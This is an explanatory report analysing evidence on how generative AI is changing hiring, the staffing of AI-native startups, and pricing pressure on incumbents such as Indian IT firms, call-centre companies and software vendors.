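Both sets of figures could be right. The Philippine total includes firms that do accounting, medical administration and other office work for foreign clients, so it could rise while call centre jobs fall. Companies may also be moving their remaining calls to cheaper countries while AI reduces the number of calls that need a person. The Philippines could then gain jobs for a time while the number worldwide falls.

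The sources also differ, and neither is a complete count of call centres. Revelio relies heavily on online professional profiles, which cover some countries and kinds of worker better than others. The association represents companies that want foreign clients and investors to see a growing industry.

Together, the figures suggest a modest global decline, probably due in part to AI. They don't support the claim that companies have already replaced most of their agents. Something fairly similar happened at Klarna, where AI took over much of the routine work but the company still needed people.

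### Fewer junior hires

Firms can shrink without announcing layoffs. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 150 leave each year, and it normally replaces them all, hiring 100 people under 26. If it replaces only half of them, its workforce falls by 7.5% in a year without any layoffs, and Challenger will probably have nothing to count. If it halves hiring in every age group, it hires 50 fewer people under 26.

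AT&T and the smaller Danish firms that adopted AI limited their staff numbers this way. Young workers should be the first to notice, because they are looking for their first jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment declined in occupations exposed to AI, and this is still among the most important evidence. They found the decline mainly in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks, and much less where people used it to help them work. Pay changed little. They also compared workers of different ages within the same firm, so a general downturn at technology companies can't easily explain the result.

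In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger studied résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They identified firms that were adopting generative AI by searching for advertisements for jobs integrating it into the firm's operations.

From early 2023, the number of junior employees at these adopting firms fell relative to other firms, and after six quarters the gap was about 8%. Senior employment kept growing. Most of the change in junior employment came from slower hiring, not from more people leaving.

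The main weakness is that firms did not adopt AI at random. A company that advertises for AI specialists may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway, especially if it hired many in 2021. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025), Andy Challenger named the end of the pandemic hiring boom as one cause of job cuts. American interest rates also began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, which made it more expensive for fast-growing companies to hire. Comparing junior and senior employees in the same firm removes some of this problem, but firms usually find it easiest to stop hiring juniors when money is tight.

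Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces that had adopted chatbots did not account for the decline in young workers' employment in Denmark, which is a further reason for caution.

The evidence that AI has reduced junior hiring at some firms is stronger than the evidence that it has caused mass layoffs. It is less clear that AI does the work those juniors would have done. Senior staff may be doing that work with help from AI, or the firm may have postponed it. It should become easier to tell which is happening as today's senior staff leave, because a firm that hired few juniors will have fewer people ready to replace them.

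## 2020 to 2026: how AI-native startups are staffed and how they perform

A new firm has nobody to lay off and no old processes to replace, so its founders can hire for the work AI doesn't do. If AI can replace much labour, startups built around it should need fewer people than other startups of the same age and kind. They do employ fewer people, and investors value them at least as highly. It is harder to tell whether they are more productive.

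### Which startups count as AI-native

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) studies companies that went through Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024, and a larger group of American startups that closed their first round of venture capital in those years. Y Combinator is an American programme that invests in startups and coaches them for a few months.

In *The rise of the AI native firm*, Buteau reports that 990 of the 2,891 Y Combinator startups in the study had given themselves a public AI tag. The other 1,901 formed the comparison group. For the larger sample, from the investment database PitchBook, Kim and Koning trained a program to recognise AI startups from their descriptions. Given one AI startup and one other startup, the program would rate the AI startup as more likely to be one about 81% of the time. Its mistakes blur the difference between the groups, which may be one reason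 the results are weaker in this sample.

A tag shows how a company wants others to see it. Some startups may have used the tag for marketing, while others that rely heavily on AI may not have added it.

The staffing figures come from Revelio Labs' records as of January 2025. Marginal Revolution's *AI-Native Firms* (2026) notes that the results therefore predate the best current tools.

### Fewer people, especially juniors and managers

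The table compares AI-native startups with other startups from the same industry and years. All figures except those in the PitchBook row are for Y Combinator companies.

| | AI-native startups compared with others |
|---|---|
| Number of employees | 25% lower |
| Number of employees, PitchBook sample | 12% lower |
| Engineers' share of staff | 13% higher |
| Senior workers' share | About 20% higher |
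| Entry-level workers' share | About 15% lower |
| Managers' share | About 15% lower |
| Depth of hierarchy | Half a level less |

The raw gap is much larger. The average AI startup from Y Combinator had about 13 employees and the average non-AI one had 42, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*. Much of that difference is probably because the AI startups are younger and have had less time to hire. But AI-native startups were still smaller three years after leaving the programme, so they weren't just slow to start hiring.

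The changes in share are relative to the shares at other startups. Engineers' share was 5 percentage points higher at AI-native startups, which implies that engineers made up about 38% of staff at the others. Entry-level workers' share was about 4 points lower than the roughly 27% at other startups. An ordinary startup with 40 people would then have about 15 engineers and 11 entry-level workers, and an AI-native one with 30 people would have about 13 and 7. The AI-native startup would have slightly fewer engineers, but non-engineers would account for most of the difference in headcount.

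AI may not be the only reason these teams are small. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* quotes Kim and Koning's finding that the staff are more likely to have graduated from elite institutions and to work in Silicon Valley. Ten experienced engineers might need few juniors or managers whatever they were building. Kim and Koning describe their results as correlations.

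They also found that AI-native startups had valuations comparable to those of other startups. A comparable valuation with 25% fewer staff works out to about a third more per employee. In the PitchBook sample, valuation per employee was 76% higher, but having 12% fewer staff would raise it by only about 14%. Most of the 76% difference seems to come from investors paying more for the whole company.

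A startup's valuation is the price investors paid for a stake, scaled up to the whole firm. It depends on the profits they hope the firm will make years later, and investors have been unusually keen on AI. High valuations per employee are therefore good evidence that investors don't see a small team as a weakness, but they don't reliably measure how much each employee produces.

### AI in the work and AI in the product

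Kim and Koning describe two ways AI could make a firm smaller. In the "process channel", employees use AI to do their own work, as when an engineer writes code with an AI assistant. In the "product channel", the firm builds AI into what it sells, and the product does work that people used to do for customers.

Gamma, a startup whose software makes presentations, is an example of the second. Its customers type a request and revise the result with the software, so a new customer adds to Gamma's AI bill but creates little work for its staff. A design agency can give its designers AI tools, but someone there still has to discuss each new order, design the slides and revise them.

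To test whether startups that use AI in their own work have fewer employees, Kim and Koning searched job advertisements for the names of AI tools. AI-native startups named such tools about 2.6 times as often as other startups, but firms that named them were no smaller after controlling for other differences. Firms that built AI into their products had about ten fewer employees than comparable firms. The gap was widest in services such as healthcare and media, where AI-native startups had about 30% as many staff as their peers.

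This evidence supports the product channel more strongly than it counts against the process channel. A startup whose engineers all use an AI coding tool doesn't need to mention it in an advertisement, so the measure will miss a lot of AI use. A firm may also use the time that AI saves to produce more, without changing its headcount.

When a startup's product does its customers' work, much of the labour it saves is at the customers' companies. FazeShift, which has ten employees, sells software that sends other companies' invoices, chases late payments and matches incoming payments to invoices. A large company that buys it may need fewer accounts clerks, but only if it reorganises its accounts department. FazeShift's small staff shows that a few people can supply the software, but not that its customers have reorganised.

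Comparisons between pairs of companies can exaggerate how much labour AI saves. Meyer, in *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped*, contrasts Legion Health, an AI psychiatry company with 28 employees, with Intellect, a mental health company with 446 that relies on human therapists. But without knowing how many patients each company treats, and how well, we can't tell from these figures how much labour a treatment takes.

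### An experiment with 515 startups

Founders who build around AI may differ from other founders in ways that affect how they hire. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning avoided this problem in *Mapping AI into Production* (2026) by running a randomised experiment. They recruited 515 startups from a three-month online programme at the business school INSEAD. The median startup had four people, and a little over half had already launched a product.

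Every startup received about $25,000 worth of AI credits and tools, three hours of technical training a week, and a weekly one-hour workshop. Only the content of the workshop differed between the two groups. The 260 startups in the control group studied standard entrepreneurship topics, such as how to identify a customer and test an idea. The 255 in the treated group studied how other firms had reorganised around AI, with diagrams of those firms' work before and after.

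In one case, the founder of Ryz Labs gives the same product specification to several AI coding tools at once and tests the resulting versions with users, rather than spending months on one design. In another, Ranger began by testing software for customers by hand. Its founder learned which steps were routine, automated them, and put off raising money until the business was more mature.

| Outcome | Treated group compared with control group |
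|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 8.8 instead of 6.1 (44% more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 11 percentage points higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The result for AI uses is the most reliable. Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) listed AI uses as a main outcome in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, the plan they registered at the start of the programme. Two people checked each reported use independently, and a third settled disagreements. Only 1.6% of startups dropped out, so dropouts can't explain much of the result.

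Revenue was a secondary outcome, and a few very successful startups account for much of the gain. The largest effects were at the 90th percentile and above. Suppose that of 100 startups, 50 earn nothing, 45 earn $2,000 each and five earn $22,000 each, for a total of $200,000. If only the top five earned more, at $58,000 each, total revenue would be 1.9 times as high. A founder who took the course would have a better chance of a big success, but the typical founder would earn no more.

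The actual sums were probably also small. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one successful startup that went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue and four paying customers during the programme. At that scale, one contract can double a firm's revenue.

Thinking Aides' *The Mapping Problem*, a reader's critique of the experiment, cites a chart showing that 46.6% of treated startups had any revenue, compared with 48.1% of the control group. This is odd if treated startups were more likely to gain paying customers, though the chart may not adjust for differences between the startups at the outset. It suggests that the difference in revenue came from startups earning more, rather than from more startups having any revenue. The critique also notes that the researchers counted tasks but did not measure how well the startups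 did them.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes an estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by about 26%. The treated startups found 2.7 more uses, and a 26% increase compounded 2.7 times multiplies revenue by roughly 1.9, so the estimate divides the same overall effect among the uses and is not separate evidence. It assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by leading founders to more uses. The Ranger case could also have helped by encouraging founders to start selling before they had a finished product.

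The same case may also have affected how much capital founders sought. Treated founders sought about $220,000 less than the control group, which implies roughly $340,000 rather than $560,000, a difference statistically significant at the 5% level. AI may well have made their plans cheaper. One founder reported producing in a few hours what had previously cost $1,000 from outside developers. But the case they had just studied described a company that did well by raising money late, and some founders may have copied it.

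The figures for capital and labour describe founders' plans for raising money and hiring, not what they later did. The demand for labour still suggests that the treated startups used AI to do more with the people they had rather than to manage with fewer. The experiment lasted about ten weeks, and the paper appeared too soon to report the third main outcome in the registered plan, whether the startups were still operating six months after the programme.

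### The mapping problem

Both groups had the same tools and technical training, so the control group's main disadvantage was not knowing where else to use the tools. Kim, Kim and Koning call this the "mapping problem", in which a firm has to discover where and how AI creates value in its production process.

FazeShift's business shows why the best use of AI is not obvious. Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes the usual way of collecting payments as eight steps in which clerks move information between spreadsheets, accounting software, bank websites and email. A clerk who asks how AI could help will probably think of drafting the emails, a point solution that leaves the other steps unchanged. The gain is larger if AI runs the whole sequence and people handle only the exceptions.

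Buteau reports in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that both groups in the experiment used AI about equally for research, writing and drafting sales messages, but the treated group used it more for developing products, planning strategy and automating operations. Founders with technical backgrounds did not gain noticeably more than others, and neither did startups already doing well. That makes it less likely that the control group simply lacked skill.

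These founders had joined a programme about AI, but they still missed uses that a few hours of examples helped others to find. They missed them even though a team of four has no middle managers protecting their headcount and few routines to unlearn, and the founder can change everyone's job in a day. Some of the delay at large firms would therefore probably remain even if every manager wanted to restructure.

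The startups could easily act on the information, but the same information might achieve less in a large firm. A founder who sees a better arrangement can try it the same week, while a department head usually needs other departments to agree first. The experiment shows that a lack of information can hold back a firm that is free to change, but it can't show how much information alone would help a firm that isn't.

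### More startups, with fewer people in each

AI may also increase the number of startups by making them cheaper to run and giving founders new things to sell. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, compares American industries by how much of their work people were doing with AI, measured from the tasks people brought to Anthropic's Claude in December 2024. After ChatGPT's release, startup formation rose 20% more in industries with high AI use than in those with lower use.

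The difference was already statistically significant in the first quarter of 2023, which left people little time after ChatGPT's release to plan businesses around it, although AI image generators had come out in August 2022. Technology companies were also laying people off at the time, and some of those workers may have started firms because they needed work. Bena and colleagues reply that founders tended to come from growing employers and did not appear to take a pay cut. This makes layoffs less likely to be the main explanation, but the researchers could trace founders' backgrounds for only about a third of the startups in that part of the study.

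New startups in exposed industries had 25% fewer employees, yet total employment in new firms rose by 7%. The two figures must cover different sets of firms, because 20% more firms with 25% fewer employees each would employ 10% fewer people in total. The total employment figure comes from official records of all firms less than two years old, while the staffing figure comes from Crunchbase, which lists the kind of company venture capitalists look for. AI may have shrunk those companies more than it shrank new businesses in general.

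*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out. They had an average of 11 employees. Employment fell by 8% at a startup whose tasks were all exposed to AI, relative to one with no exposure. The average startup had 31% of its tasks exposed, which implies a fall of about 2.5%, or a quarter of one job.

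The effect is small, but it appeared within two quarters and came mainly from people leaving, whereas large firms have mostly cut back on hiring. The fall was largest where founders had a background in coding or computer science. In the INSEAD experiment, a technical background made little difference, perhaps because everyone had received technical training and the tools had become easier to use.

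The more exposed startups were also about 20% more likely to reach the top quarter for sales per employee. Their contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, rose by 64%, but AI can generate a lot of code without making a product more valuable. Gupta and colleagues found almost no change in total startup employment and a 6% rise in the number of new startups in exposed markets, compared with the 20% rise that Bena and colleagues found. The two studies' results differ on whether AI has created jobs in new firms, but both show more startups with fewer people in each.

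### Revenue per employee

Some AI-native startups earn a lot of revenue per employee, and revenue is a closer measure of output than valuation. Vereckey's *Why AI-driven enterprises are the future of entrepreneurship* cites Paul Cheek, a lecturer at MIT, who said that Bolt.new, which sells an AI tool for building apps, had $1.3 million in annual recurring revenue per full-time employee in March 2025. Cheek contrasted it with Bench, a bookkeeping company that had as little as $23,000 per employee before it filed for bankruptcy. Gamma, a case in Kim and Koning's study, had $50 million in annual revenue and about 30 employees, or about $1.7 million per employee.

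Large firms can match these figures. Meta had about $164.5 billion in revenue in 2024 and 74,067 employees at the end of the year, or $2.2 million per employee. Meta and Gamma both sell software that can serve another customer with very little extra labour, which was possible long before generative AI. Bench did its customers' bookkeeping, so much of the gap between it and Bolt.new comes from the kind of business rather than from AI.

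"Annual recurring revenue" can also mislead, because a company usually calculates it by multiplying the latest month's subscription revenue by twelve. Bolt.new was five months old in March 2025, so it couldn't have collected a year's revenue, and some customers may have cancelled before the year was out.

An AI-native startup pays part of what it saves on wages to its AI suppliers. Venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz calculates that Anthropic spends 2.3 times as much on computing as on payroll, while leading software firms spend 0.4 times as much. Anthropic trains its own models, so its ratio is probably higher than that of most startups. The table applies the two ratios to hypothetical firms that have equal revenue and pay $150,000 per employee.

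| | Conventional firm | AI-native firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0m | $10.0m |
| Employees | 40 | 15 |
| Payroll | $6.0m | $2.25m |
| Computing | $2.4m | $5.2m |
| Total of these costs | $8.4m | $7.4m |
| Revenue per employee | $250,000 | $667,000 |

The AI-native firm has 2.7 times the revenue per employee, but its costs are only about 12% lower. If its computing bill rose by half, it would make no profit. Lower AI prices would help it, but competitors would get them too and might pass the savings on to customers.

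Investors' money can also inflate revenue per employee. If a startup spends $12 million serving customers who pay it $10 million, investors cover the loss and revenue per employee still looks high. This can be a sensible way to win customers early, but it doesn't show that the startup can do the work more cheaply than anyone else. Profit after AI bills would be a better measure, but private companies seldom publish it.

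The companies that publish revenue per employee are mostly those with high figures. Startups that stayed small because their products sold poorly rarely appear in articles about efficient teams. Kim and Koning's samples are much broader, but they include only firms that had already received investment from Y Combinator or a venture capitalist.

### Startups are not small versions of large firms

All these studies compare startups with other startups. Knowing that a 30-person company has ten fewer people than its peers doesn't help much in estimating how many people a bank with 50,000 employees needs. The bank may have to support products it sold twenty years ago, answer to regulators in several countries and serve customers whom a startup can turn away. It therefore employs some people for work that the startup doesn't have, as well as some whose work AI could take over.

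A fair comparison between an AI-native startup and an incumbent would need the full cost of doing the same job at the same quality, such as collecting payment on 1,000 invoices. The startup's cost includes AI fees and any work it leaves to the customer, and the incumbent's includes the managers and software that support its clerks. A startup that is cheaper on that measure, and whose prices cover its own costs, could take an incumbent's customers without relying on investors' money.

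## Whether AI-native startups can force large firms to restructure

A startup that does the same job more cheaply could force a large firm to restructure, but five things have to happen:

1. The startup's full costs are lower than the incumbent's.
2. It charges less, or serves customers better for the same price.
3. Customers switch to it.
4. The incumbent's profit falls.
5. The incumbent restructures while it still has enough money and customers to do so.

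If each step had an 80% chance of following from the last, all five would happen only about a third of the time. But the incumbent's profit can fall even if nobody switches, because customers may use a startup's lower price to demand a discount.

### How much cheaper a startup could be

Suppose wages are 60% of an incumbent's revenue, as they might be at a firm that mostly sells its employees' time. An entrant that needs a quarter fewer people for the same work saves 15% of that revenue (0.60 × 0.25). Kim and Koning found roughly that gap in headcount between AI-native startups and other startups, so a quarter is only a guess for the gap between an AI-native startup and a large firm.

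The entrant also has to pay for AI and for winning customers away from the incumbent. The table shows these costs per $100 of the incumbent's revenue, using invented figures.

| | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60 | $45 |
| Other costs | $30 | $30 |
| Extra AI bills | | $4 |
| Extra cost of winning customers | | $6 |
| **Total** | **$90** | **$85** |

Two-thirds of the advantage is gone. To make $5 of profit, the entrant has to charge $90, a 10% discount. The incumbent could match that price without changing how it works, though it would make no profit.

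A 10% discount is small compared with the shock that made the Minnesota mines reorganise, when Brazilian ore became over 20% cheaper than theirs. To offer a 20% discount and make the same profit, the entrant could spend only $35 on wages, so it would have to operate with 42% fewer people than the incumbent.

Some AI-native startups may be able to force large firms to restructure. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 American companies that use the Claude model. APPSO's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, mentions a startup that said it would need four times as many staff without AI. An entrant that needed only a quarter of an incumbent's staff would save $45 in wages for every $100 of revenue. But the startup could only guess how many people it would have hired without AI, and it wasn't comparing itself with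 an incumbent.

The saving is much smaller where wages are a smaller share of revenue. An insurer pays out most of its revenue in claims, so if wages are 12% of premiums, employing a quarter fewer staff saves only 3% of premiums. An AI-native insurer would probably gain more by predicting claims better, but doing so requires data that older insurers already have.

The incumbent can also rent the same AI models, so part of the entrant's advantage lasts only until the incumbent reorganises. A founder who expects this may prefer to sell AI to large firms instead of competing with them. FazeShift sells invoicing software, and Sierra, founded in 2023, sells AI agents that answer other companies' customers. Startups like these make it easier for large firms to restructure but don't threaten those that don't. They are a greater threat to the outsourcing companies that used to do the work.

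### How long it takes to grow

Suppose a startup with $20 million in annual sales triples them in each of the next two years and then doubles them in each of the following four. Very few companies ever grow this fast, yet after six years its sales would be $2.88 billion, less than 3% of a $100 billion market.

If that market also grew by 5% a year, it would reach $134 billion. The startup would then have about 2% of it, and the other firms' combined sales would still have risen by $31 billion. Their executives might reasonably see little need to reorganise.

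Some AI startups grow quickly at first. *Sierra vs Decagon*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates that Sierra's annual recurring revenue rose from $20 million to $100 million in the year to October 2025. It also estimates that Sierra charges about $1.50 for each query it resolves, roughly a tenth of what human agents cost.

With prices that low, market share badly understates the threat. If each dollar paid to a startup replaces $10 of human work, $2.9 billion in sales replaces $29 billion of work, more than a quarter of the original market. At a 10% discount, it would replace only $3.2 billion. But the price per resolved query makes Sierra look cheaper than it is, because its customers still need people for the queries its agents can't resolve.

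Growth can also be much slower. The American insurer Lemonade, which has promoted its use of AI from the start, sold its first policies in 2016. By early 2025 its customers were paying about $1 billion a year in premiums, around a thousandth of what Americans spend on property and casualty insurance. It had not yet made an annual profit.

### Lower prices can hurt before customers leave

Lower bids from entrants can reduce an incumbent's profit much sooner than lost market share can. Suppose an incumbent has $100 of revenue and $10 of profit. If an entrant wins 3% of its customers, the incumbent loses at most $3 of profit, and less if it can cut costs. If the remaining customers use the entrant's quote to get 5% off, the incumbent loses nearly $5 more, or about half its original profit.

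A larger price cut is hard to absorb without restructuring. If the incumbent had to charge 25% less for the same work, its revenue would fall to $75. To keep a 10% margin, it would have to cut costs from $90 to $67.50. If its non-wage costs stayed at $30, wages would have to fall from $60 to $37.50, a cut of more than a third.

Investors can react earlier still, because a share price depends on profits many years ahead. If investors expect a firm to earn $10 a year forever and discount future profits at 10%, the firm is worth $100. If they then expect profits to shrink by 5% a year, its value falls to about $67, even though it will earn the same this year and hasn't lost a customer. Executives who own a lot of shares will notice. But investors' fear can fade quickly, and an executive may try to calm them by announcing an AI product rather than by redesigning how the firm works.

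### Price cuts in Indian IT services

India's IT companies run and maintain software for large firms around the world and have traditionally charged by the hour. They offer some of the best evidence from 2026 that AI can force established firms to cut prices.

The chief executive of Persistent Systems, a mid-sized Indian firm, told Reuters that clients wanted the same work for 25 to 30% less (Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh (2026), in *AI reshapes India’s IT services sector contracts*). The head of another, Hexaware, said AI could lower the price of routine projects by up to 25%, according to 中财网's *AI将IT服务价格压低25% 外包巨头加速业务转型* (2026). Some clients are renegotiating before their contracts end because AI has cut the time and number of people the work requires, according to Dhruvaraj (2026), in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*.

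Firms are also changing how they charge, which affects whether they gain from using fewer people. Suppose a job takes 1,000 hours, the client pays $50 an hour, and staff cost $35 an hour. The supplier makes $15,000. AI then cuts the job to 700 hours.

| | Client pays | Staff cost | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, by the hour | $50,000 | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| With AI, by the hour | $35,000 | $24,500 | $10,500 |
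| With AI, for a fixed $40,000 | $40,000 | $24,500 | $15,500 |

Under hourly billing, the supplier loses money by becoming more efficient. With the fixed price, the client pays 20% less and the supplier earns slightly more than before, ignoring AI fees. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), one of India's largest firms, said about 80% of the contracts in its segment for finance, human resources and other business services now depended on results. HCLTech accepted a contract with the German utility E.ON that pays nothing in the first year, with later payments depending partly on efficiency gains, according to people familiar with the deal.

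The pressure came mainly from clients and other established firms. From April to June 2026, sales grew by 16% at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, both mid-sized firms, but by only 1 to 3% at four of the largest companies. AI has made a huge workforce less of an advantage in winning contracts. Ishwarbharath and colleagues don't attribute any of the lost work to an AI-native startup.

Executives also told Reuters that their companies were losing some work because clients had used AI to bring it in-house. Hexaware's chief executive said his company hadn't lost a contract that way. Both can be true, because a client can give a supplier less work without cancelling the contract.

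It is less clear how far the firms have restructured. TCS cut more than 12,000 jobs in 2025 and was the only Indian IT company to announce mass layoffs, though others expect to hire fewer new graduates. The case is good evidence that customers can force down prices before a startup takes much of the market. It is weaker evidence that startups caused the pressure, since clients may have demanded discounts just because they knew what AI could do.

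### Call centres and homework help

Call centre companies should be vulnerable to startups such as Sierra. In mid-2026 Concentrix, one of the two largest, reported operating income of $95.4 million, down 36% from a year earlier. Its shares fell more than 21% before the market opened. Shares in its larger rival, Teleperformance, which had announced nothing, fell about 13%.

Concentrix had lowered its forecast for annual revenue by only about 1%. The Next Web's *Call-centre stocks slide as investors worry AI makes them uninvestable* also mentions work moving to cheaper countries, which lowers revenue even if people still do the work. The article doesn't identify a contract that either company lost to an AI rival.

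Teleperformance, now called TP, said in November that it expected its 2026 sales to fall, excluding acquisitions and exchange-rate changes, according to ABC Bourse's *Après un été délicat, TP anticipe désormais un recul de ses ventes* (2026). But its third-quarter sales outside content moderation grew 2%, according to ABC Bourse's *TP (Ex Teleperformance)* (2026). If AI startups were rapidly taking over customer service, we would expect those sales to be shrinking too.

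The Anthropic interviews suggest why outsourcing companies may lose work to AI before their clients' own employees do. According to APPSO, nine of the 58 companies had reduced their outsourcing of software development, customer service or legal work, but only two had eliminated jobs and laid people off. A manager can end a supplier's contract without dismissing a colleague or running a smaller team. A large firm can therefore use AI to save money for some time before it restructures its own departments. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, so the proportions may not apply to other firms.

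Chegg, an American company that sold homework help by subscription, is a clearer case of customers leaving because of AI. In May 2023 its chief executive said ChatGPT was affecting its growth in new customers, and its shares lost almost half their value in a day. It cut about 23% of its staff in June 2024 and about 21% that November. By early 2025 it had 31% fewer subscribers than a year earlier, and it cut another 22% of its staff that May and 45% in October.

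Students could cancel easily and use ChatGPT for free, so little kept them from switching. Google's AI summaries also reduced the number of people visiting Chegg's site. But Chegg made its first large cuts about a year after the warning and its largest more than two years after. The cuts mainly shrank the company to fit its lower sales. A large loss of customers can make a firm cut jobs without making it better at its remaining work.

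There is little public evidence that AI-native startups have forced large firms to restructure. Startups may have won contracts that neither they nor their customers announced, and large firms have little reason to say why they lost a customer. But the best-documented pressure on large firms has come from clients, mid-sized rivals and free chatbots.

### When AI laboratories enter their customers' markets

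An AI laboratory could be a more dangerous entrant than a startup, because it already has the model, the money and many business customers. On 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, that could automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The following Tuesday, share prices fell by nearly 18% at Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database, by 14% at RELX and by 19.7% at LegalZoom, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). *Claude Cowork plugins trigger a SaaS stock selloff* reports that an index of American software companies lost more than $285 billion in market value that day. Shares in cybersecurity companies fell later in February, after Anthropic introduced a tool that finds and fixes weaknesses in software.

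Investors feared that law firms might buy Anthropic's tools instead of Thomson Reuters' software, or that companies might use AI to build their own programs. They also feared that customers might employ fewer people, which would hurt software companies that charge per user. If a client cuts its staff by 10%, such a company loses 10% of that client's fees, even without a new competitor. But those staff cuts would happen only once large firms restructured, so they can't explain what would make firms restructure.

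Building software in-house has costs that are easy to overlook. APPSO describes an operations director at a large law firm who planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but gave up after working out what it would cost. AI had made the program much easier to write, but someone would still have to maintain it.

On 24 February, Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect directly to products from DocuSign, LegalZoom and Salesforce. It also showed how Thomson Reuters had used Anthropic's software to rebuild its legal assistant, CoCounsel. LexisNexis, which RELX owns, added Anthropic's legal plug-in to its platform the same day. Thomson Reuters' shares gained 11% and RELX's 5.5%, according to the Law Gazette. Within a month, investors had stopped treating Anthropic as a competitor of these companies and started treating it as their supplier.

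The threat was also narrower than the share prices suggested. It applied more to Thomson Reuters' tools for automating legal work than to its database, and the company had already planned to spend more than $200 million on generative AI in both 2025 and 2026 (Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*). That investment was under way before the shares fell, so the fall can't have caused it.

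A main index of software shares lost more than 26% between late January and April, but by 6 October it was 5% higher than at the start of the year, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). Between March and October, analysts raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6%, which would be unlikely if customers were leaving in large numbers.

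By late November, software shares were slightly down for the year. 财联社's *美股AI风向变了* (2026), a Chinese market report, describes investors picking likely winners instead of selling the whole industry. They favoured companies with many customers and data that nobody else had.

These share prices are weak evidence of whether software companies reorganised their own work. Jose quotes a strategist who expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when more data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat to traditional software firms.

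### Where a startup has the best chance

In 1982 the economist William Baumol described a "contestable" market as one that firms can enter freely and leave without losing what they invested. In such a market, even an incumbent with no current competitors has to keep its prices low, because a newcomer could arrive, undercut it and leave. According to an essay on the website Hypercompetition, AI lowers barriers to entry that come from knowledge and capital, but not from regulation, physical infrastructure or trust. The essay doesn't measure this, but the distinction is useful for comparing industries.

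| | Software | Customer service | Professional services | Insurance and banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Switching** | Easy for small tools, hard for core systems | Fairly easy, one type of query at a time | Easy for a new project, hard halfway through | Easy for car insurance, less common for bank accounts |
| **Licensing** | Little | Little | Strict for law and audit, little for consulting | Strict, with capital requirements |
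| **Trust** | Security matters most | Most mistakes are cheap to fix | Mistakes can be costly and hard to spot | Customers need the firm to last for years |
| **Data** | Often in the incumbent's system | The client usually has it | Confidential to each client | Long records of claims and loans |
| **Distribution** | Bundles and large sales teams | Competitive bids | Reputation and personal contacts | Brokers, branches and comparison websites |

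Customer service looks like the easiest of the four to enter. A company can have an AI agent answer customers' questions about late deliveries, compare the results with those of its human agents, and expand the trial if it goes well. It can quickly see whether customers are satisfied. Routine IT work is similar when automated tests can check the result, which may be why prices for it have already fallen.

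The cost of switching software varies widely. A team can replace a note-taking app in an afternoon, but a manufacturer that replaces its accounting system has to move years of records and reconnect every program that uses them. If a startup's product saves a client $10,000 a year but switching costs $40,000, the client needs four years to recover the cost, and by then a better product may exist. AI could reduce that cost by moving the data and rewriting the connections, which would help startups even if their own products didn't improve.

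In law, rules on who may practise are a barrier even if AI does good work. Anthropic said licensed lawyers should review its plug-in's analysis before anyone relies on it, according to DIGIT. Most American states also bar non-lawyers from owning law firms, which makes it hard for venture capitalists to fund one directly. A narrow service can still win approval. In 2025 the regulator for England and Wales authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts.

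Banks are hard to displace even when switching is simple. Since 2013, Britain has had a free service that moves a current account to another bank within seven working days. About a million accounts move in a typical year, in a country with more than 50 million adults. Many people don't think the benefit is worth the effort or don't consider switching at all. Insurance customers compare prices more often, but staff costs are a small part of the premium, so a startup with fewer employees can't charge much less.

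### What incumbents can do instead

A large firm that notices the threat may find something easier to do than restructure.

An incumbent can copy a startup by adding AI to its own product before the startup becomes well known. Hexaware plans to develop its own AI-native products, and TCS is sending more engineers to work inside clients' businesses. Copying the product is often enough to keep customers, even if the firm makes and sells it with the same departments as before.

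A large firm can respond to an AI-native startup by buying it. Thomson Reuters got CoCounsel by buying Casetext, a legal AI company with about 100 employees, for $650 million in 2023. The advertising group Publicis set aside about €900 million for acquisitions in 2026, focusing on AI technology and data. A purchase can bring in people who know how to work differently, but it also removes a competitor that might have forced the buyer to change. In a 2021 study of drug companies, Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated that 5 to 7% of acquisitions were "killer acquisitions", made to stop a competing project.

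An incumbent with a large bundle can add an adequate AI product at no extra charge, so a startup's product has to be much better to persuade customers to pay for it separately. Microsoft did the same with chat software in 2017, when it began including Teams in Office subscriptions. Slack, a smaller rival, complained to the European Commission in 2020 and agreed later that year to sell itself to Salesforce. In 2025 Microsoft made a binding commitment to sell cheaper versions of Office without Teams, but by then customers had had eight years to get used to Teams.

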